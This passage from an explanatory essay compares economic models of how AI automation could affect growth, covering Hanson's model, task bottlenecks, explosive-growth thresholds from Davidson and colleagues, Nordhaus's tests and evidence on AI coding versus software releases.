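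The dependence can also speed up growth. In the run above, hardware growth slows because its price stops falling. If the price keeps falling at Hanson's rate, a richer economy buys more chips, which bring more software progress, which makes the economy richer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that training algorithms have improved about 5.4-fold for each tenfold increase in training compute. If running efficiency followed the same rule, output growth would settle at about 3.5 log points a year, higher than in the tenfold column. If efficiency improved more than about 8.3-fold for each tenfold increase in hardware, the model would have no steady growth rate.

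AI researchers could also make s rise with hardware held fixed. By the calculation of Chan and colleagues, s would rise tenfold within about 17 months. If it went from 0.92 to 9.2, output in Hanson's model would double every 24 days. No economy could build anything that fast, so the equation isn't useful for studying this case.

### How much the other assumptions matter

The exponents matter as much as the choice of counting method. In Hanson's variant with exponents 20 per cent larger, hardware alone gives output growth of about 1.52 log points a year, slightly more than the original exponents give with a 2.5-fold yearly software gain. With both the larger exponents and that software gain, output doubles about every seven weeks.

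Keeping some jobs for people has the opposite effect. Hanson considers a case where customers insist on human service in some jobs, and human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05 out of the original 0.25. Output then doubles every 27 months with hardware alone. Extending the calculation to software shortens the doubling time to 8.6 months at s = 0.92 and 4.3 months at s = 2.30. People's wages in the protected jobs rise with output instead of falling with the price of machines.

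The steady growth rates also apply only after a large adjustment in the rest of the economy. In Hanson's example, investors behave in a way that keeps interest rates constant, and they demand a return higher than the growth rate of their consumption. If output grew by 1.45 log points a year, interest would have to be around 150 per cent. His exponents imply that ordinary capital is worth ten years of output at 5 per cent interest, but only four months of output at 150 per cent. The equation doesn't show how long the economy would take to make this adjustment, or how fast it would grow in the meantime.

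All these runs also assume that machine workers can replace people one for one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead models physical equipment and information processing as complements. In such an economy, a 15-fold increase in machine thinkers would raise output by less than it does in these runs.

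## Whether more AI systems mean proportionally more output

An economy with 15 times as many machine thinkers would produce 15 times as much only if production required nothing but thinking. Even in Hanson's model, jobs reserved for people slow growth. If those jobs have an exponent of 0.05 in the production function, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

That lowers the growth rate by about a third. Larger human shares lower it much more, as the next table shows. The table extends Hanson's equation to other human shares and to software that improves 2.5-fold a year.

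| Exponent that human labour keeps | Doubling time, hardware only | Doubling time, software improves 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 5.7 months |
| 0.05 | 27 months | 8.6 months |
| 0.10 | 39 months | 13 months |
| 0.20 | 8 years | 43 months |
| 0.25 (people do all the work) | 16 years | 16 years |

When people keep a weight of 0.20, machines have taken over only a fifth of labour's weight, but growth is already twice its old rate with hardware alone and more than four times that rate with software as well.

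Hanson assumes that the elasticity of substitution between inputs is 1, which keeps the human share of income fixed however cheap machine work becomes. With a human share of 0.05, each hundredfold increase in machine labour raises output 2.5-fold if nothing else changes, so the protected jobs slow growth but never stop it. If the elasticity is below 1, the human share rises as machine work gets cheaper, and an economy that started in the second row of the table would move towards the bottom.

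### Instructions and physical action

Physical work could be a bottleneck too, even if customers accept machines everywhere. In *Hardware and Software*, Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) start from the observation that all production requires physical action and instructions for it. They call whatever performs the action "hardware", including human muscle, factory machines, vehicles and computers. They call whatever supplies the instructions "software", including human thought.

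Both words are much wider here than in the rest of the dispute. A lorry is hardware in this sense, and an accountant's work is software. "Physical capacity" and "instructions" are safer names for the two:

output = F(physical capacity, instructions)

physical capacity = human physical labour + machines

instructions = technological knowledge × (human skill × number of workers + quality of algorithms × compute)

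People and machines can replace each other within each of the two sums. A forklift can do a porter's lifting, and a program can do a clerk's arithmetic. But instructions can replace physical capacity only to a small extent, if at all, so the function F has an elasticity of substitution below 1. For example, better routing software lets a warehouse move more goods with the same forklifts, but once every forklift is always moving by the best route, the warehouse needs more forklifts to increase output further.

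Compute appears on both sides because chips are machines and also set how much code can run. The last product in the third equation restates the AI population identity. Hardware-only and combined forecasters therefore disagree about one term inside "instructions", and neither group forecasts the physical capacity that those instructions would direct.

With unlimited instructions, output per unit of physical capacity approaches a ceiling. Growiec and colleagues leave the elasticity open, but a simple example shows how much growth depends on it. Suppose machines can do all physical work and the stock of them is worth three years of output. If the economy invests a quarter of its output and 5 per cent of the stock wears out each year, the stock grows by 25 ÷ 3 − 5, or about 3.3 per cent a year. If the two inputs have equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited instructions double the output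 from each machine, and growth rises to about 12 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.61, output per machine almost triples and growth rises to about 20 per cent, while with an elasticity of zero neither changes.

Once output per machine nears its ceiling, the number of AI systems hardly matters. If a much smaller number already ran every machine well, sixteen billion would raise growth by barely more. But the economy can keep building machines, so abundant instructions can raise the growth rate permanently even if machines and instructions are strict complements. Growiec and colleagues expect full automation and growth about ten times as fast as today's. Human thought has been the input that is hard to multiply, and once production no longer needs it, both remaining inputs can grow through investment.

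Growiec and colleagues' evidence from the United States between 1968 and 2019 loosely fits this picture. Instructions grew faster than physical capacity throughout, and human capital contributed most to growth, followed by digital software. However, they assume that all technological progress occurs in instructions, because in their view physical work can become more plentiful but not better. The finding that instructions grew faster partly reflects that assumption.

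The framework also treats energy, raw materials and data as free and unlimited. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it is a large one because AI's power use is nearly doubling each year.

### Feedback through research and investment

AI systems can also do research and pay for their own expansion, so the growth rate of output could rise as output increases. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, about seven times the rate in Hanson's economy before machines replace labour.

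The historical argument for taking such a number seriously draws on the past 10,000 years. For most of that time, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again, so growth accelerated. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more researchers, and growth in output per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant for 150 years. AI workers would restore this feedback loop, because an economy can use its output to build more of them.

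*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete model of this loop. The model links the quality of AI software, the quality of computing hardware and the general technology of the rest of the economy. AI workers can help improve all three. They can also produce goods, and part of the proceeds buys more chips to run more AI workers. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of the economy today, how quickly each field runs into diminishing returns, and the share of tasks that AI takes over in each sector.

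A stripped-down version shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does a share x of the tasks in every sector, and the number of AI workers rises by 1 per cent. Research effort then rises by x per cent everywhere. Let r be the returns to research effort in each field, with illustrative values of 5 for chips, 1.2 for software and a third for general technology. The number of AI workers rises again through four routes:

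- Better chips add 5x per cent.
- Better software adds 1.2x per cent.
- More production, including the reinvestment it pays for, adds x per cent of output, which buys x per cent more chips.
- Better general technology adds about 0.5x per cent in the same way.

The total is 7.7x per cent. If x is below 1 ÷ 7.7, or about 13 per cent, the total is less than 1 per cent, so each round of growth is smaller than the last and the economy settles at a steady, faster rate. If x is above that, each round is larger than the last.

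Davidson and his co-authors also arrive at 13 per cent, using returns estimated from historical data. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the research by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, adds that automating 8 per cent of tasks would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. The last few percentage points matter most because the rounds of feedback compound. If each round is half the size of the previous one, the total gain is twice the initial gain, but if each is nine-tenths the size, the total is ten times the initial gain.

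The simplified condition can also show which loops suffice.

| What AI automates | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| The same share of every sector | 13% |
| The same share of every sector except chip research | 37% |
| Production of goods only | No share is enough |
| All software research (r = 0.95), plus the same share of everything else | Under 1% |
| All software research (r = 0.5), plus the same share of everything else | 8% |

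Chip research matters most because its returns have diminished much less than those of other fields. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in chip research contributes several times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in goods production. If past returns to chip research do not continue as transistors approach physical limits, the threshold for explosive growth rises steeply towards the value in the second row.

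In the bottom two rows, where r is 0.95 or 0.5, AI researchers improving software on a fixed stock of hardware cannot sustain an acceleration, but they can if better chips and a richer economy contribute a little. Proving that a purely software-driven explosion is impossible therefore does not rule out an explosion. It would be slower, because chip designers and factories would have to take part.

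For a case like the one in the production row, Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically. This holds in a simplified case where growth is fast and steady rather than accelerating without limit. Automating research alone may not transform growth, but it would speed up a transformation that automated production had begun.

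The time between crossing the threshold and runaway growth can vary widely. Just above the threshold, it could be many decades. In one simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. Real output cannot become infinite, so the six years are best read as the time until something outside the model limits growth.

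Governments might restrict what AI may do, and land and energy are slow to expand. Research may also be hard to divide among billions of workers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this limit as a serious one, but still concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

### Weak links

Davidson and colleagues' 13 per cent figure depends mainly on the same assumption as Hanson's fixed human share, that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. They acknowledge that this rules out bottlenecks from tasks only humans can do, and that they believe such bottlenecks matter.

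Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, make the opposite assumption. In their model, tasks are weak links, with an elasticity below 1. To judge what AI might do, they measure how much past automation contributed to growth in the American economy over 70 years, and in selected industries over 40. For example, one combine harvester now threshes grain that once took many farm workers. The harvester improved enormously, but food still has to reach a shop and a kitchen, and the slower-improving steps come to account for most of the cost. Jones and Tonetti conclude that even when fast-improving machines do most tasks, the tasks left to people hold output back.

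Because of this effect, each additional AI worker adds less to output as AI workers become more plentiful. For example, an economy might have equal weights on AI work and human work, and an elasticity of 0.61. When the two are equally plentiful, 1 per cent more AI workers raise output by 0.5 per cent. After AI workers have multiplied a hundredfold, 1 per cent more of them raise output by only 0.05 per cent. After another hundredfold increase, the gain is below 0.003 per cent. Each round of feedback in the loops above would shrink accordingly. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and credit the point to Jones and Tonetti.

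The measurements behind the historical half of the argument are less reliable than the logic. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how fast tasks had moved from people to machines, and they warn in an early draft that this is the weakest part and that the numbers may change. They also assume that machines, on average, take over the tasks with the highest labour costs, which are the ones people do least productively. If so, the early gains from automation are the largest, and forecasters who extrapolate from them will overestimate the gains from automating the remaining tasks.

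Dampening applies to a fixed set of automated tasks. If AI keeps taking over new ones, people can concentrate on a shrinking remainder, and the bottleneck loosens. Suppose AI does its tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, and everyone it displaces moves to the remaining work. Ignoring physical capital, the limit on output is then

maximum output ÷ starting output = (share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

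where σ is the elasticity between tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit when σ = 0 | Limit when σ = 0.5 | Limit when σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

In the model without bottlenecks, growth becomes explosive once automation reaches 13 per cent. At that level, output in the last column could rise by at most 43 per cent, however many AI systems were running.

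But the table also includes the reply from Davidson and colleagues, who find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. For output to grow by 30 per cent a year, the share of tasks that only humans can do has to shrink by about 10 per cent a year at an elasticity of 0.61, and by 23 per cent a year at an elasticity of zero. If AI took over half of all tasks in a decade, output could grow by about 20 per cent a year at an elasticity of 0.61 and 7 per cent at an elasticity of zero, but this growth would stop when automation stopped.

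Those rates assume that displaced workers move easily into other jobs. If accountants, for example, cannot become roofers or carers, automating half of all tasks raises output less than threefold at an elasticity of 0.61, compared with 5.9-fold if they can.

What counts as an automated task also matters. Growiec and colleagues describe a job with two steps, one that an algorithm can do and one that needs a person. Although the first step is fully automated, the algorithm and the person can't replace each other in the job as a whole. When an algorithm learns the second step, the bottleneck disappears immediately. Automating the last few steps may therefore be worth far more than automating the first few, as in the bottom rows of the table, and growth could stay disappointing for a long time before it took off.

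### Compute and algorithms in GATE

*GATE* combines weak links and advancing automation in one model. Better algorithms make both training and inference compute more productive, so software progress affects output in two quite different ways.

Running more copies of an AI system on tasks it can already do brings diminishing returns almost immediately, and it then hardly matters whether the copies come from new chips or better code. Using the same progress to train a more capable system moves the economy to a lower row in the table of limits. Most of the growth comes from these more capable systems, but a count of human-level systems measures only the effect of adding copies.

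A shortage of inference chips may reduce output only slightly, because the operator loses some copies from tasks where they were already plentiful. If training runs stop growing, AI automates fewer new tasks, and growth loses its main source. How much software progress depends on larger training runs may therefore matter more to a growth forecast than the falling cost of each AI worker.

Growth is less abrupt in *GATE* than in Hanson's model because rapidly expanding chip production is costly, but it is still very fast by historical standards. Harford (2025) reports in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that Epoch AI, which built *GATE*, has suggested that growth could exceed 20 per cent a year once certain preconditions are met. At that rate, output would double in less than four years.

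### Signs in ordinary statistics

If the economy were approaching runaway growth, some of the evidence should appear in national accounts before growth itself accelerates. The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests of this kind in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). The central one concerns whether information can replace other inputs. When an input gets cheaper, its spending relative to everything else changes according to

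change in relative spending = (change in relative price)^(1 − σ)

If the price of computing falls tenfold and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2, relative spending on computing rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, relative spending falls by two-thirds, because the quantity bought grows proportionally less than the price falls. A rising share of spending therefore suggests substitution, and a falling share suggests weak links. Nordhaus also looked for a rising share of income going to capital and for accelerating productivity. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

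The longer-run trends are still mixed. Growiec and colleagues note that labour's share of income has fallen since the 1980s, which is the direction the capital test requires. But productivity growth slowed over the same period, even though chips and algorithms improved enormously.

Spending on AI looks different from the pattern Nordhaus saw. Each year, the largest cloud companies have been raising capital expenditure by about 70 per cent, while the computing power a dollar buys has risen by 49 per cent. If their spending grows about 60 per cent faster than the economy and nothing else has changed, the formula gives an elasticity of about 2.2. Counting a 2.5-fold yearly software gain as a further fall in price lowers it to about 1.4. Either figure would put the economy on the explosive side of the dividing line.

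Spending figures are not a reliable test of how demand responds to falling prices, because demand has also risen for other reasons. Companies are buying chips in the expectation of future sales, and models can now do things that no customer could buy five years ago. Chip rents also rose in 2026 while spending kept climbing, so falling prices cannot explain that increase. The spending test would become more informative if AI kept growing as a share of ordinary businesses' costs after the rush to build data centres ended.

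### From coding to finished software

Programming shows the gap between work done and output more directly, because AI has gone further there than in most occupations. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, while software releases rose by only 30 per cent.

That is what one would expect if writing code were only one part of making software. People still have to decide what to build, review and test the code, and persuade colleagues to approve it. But the two figures are consistent with both sides of the argument about weak links. They imply that coding has a weight of about a quarter in producing a release if the elasticity is 1, and about a third if it is 0.61. The two cases give clearly different results only after a much larger increase in coding. If coding activity rose a thousandfold, releases would rise almost sixfold in the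 first case and by about 80 per cent in the second.

The gap between activity and releases may also misstate what AI adds. The 180 per cent is the top of the range, activity can include code that nobody needed, and a release may contain more or better features than it used to. New projects may take a year or two to appear as releases. The bottleneck is also partly temporary if AI systems learn to review and test code as well as they write it. Even with these caveats, the figures rule out treating a doubling of machine work as a doubling of output, at least for now.

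Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is among the lowest of any economist's, expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next few years, according to Harford. His estimate depends on the share of tasks that AI affects. To illustrate this kind of reasoning, suppose AI cuts costs by 20 per cent on tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy. This saves 1 per cent of output, which adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth if the saving is spread over ten years.

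Hardware and software hardly affect such a calculation. Even if AI did all of those tasks for nothing, the saving would be about 5 per cent of output, or 0.5 percentage points of growth a year for a decade. Forecasters who agreed on the list of tasks would get almost the same answer whether they expected 16 million AI workers or 16 billion. The result would change if AI learned to do much more of the economy's work, or if it sped up research, which the calculation leaves out because it counts only a one-off saving on existing tasks.
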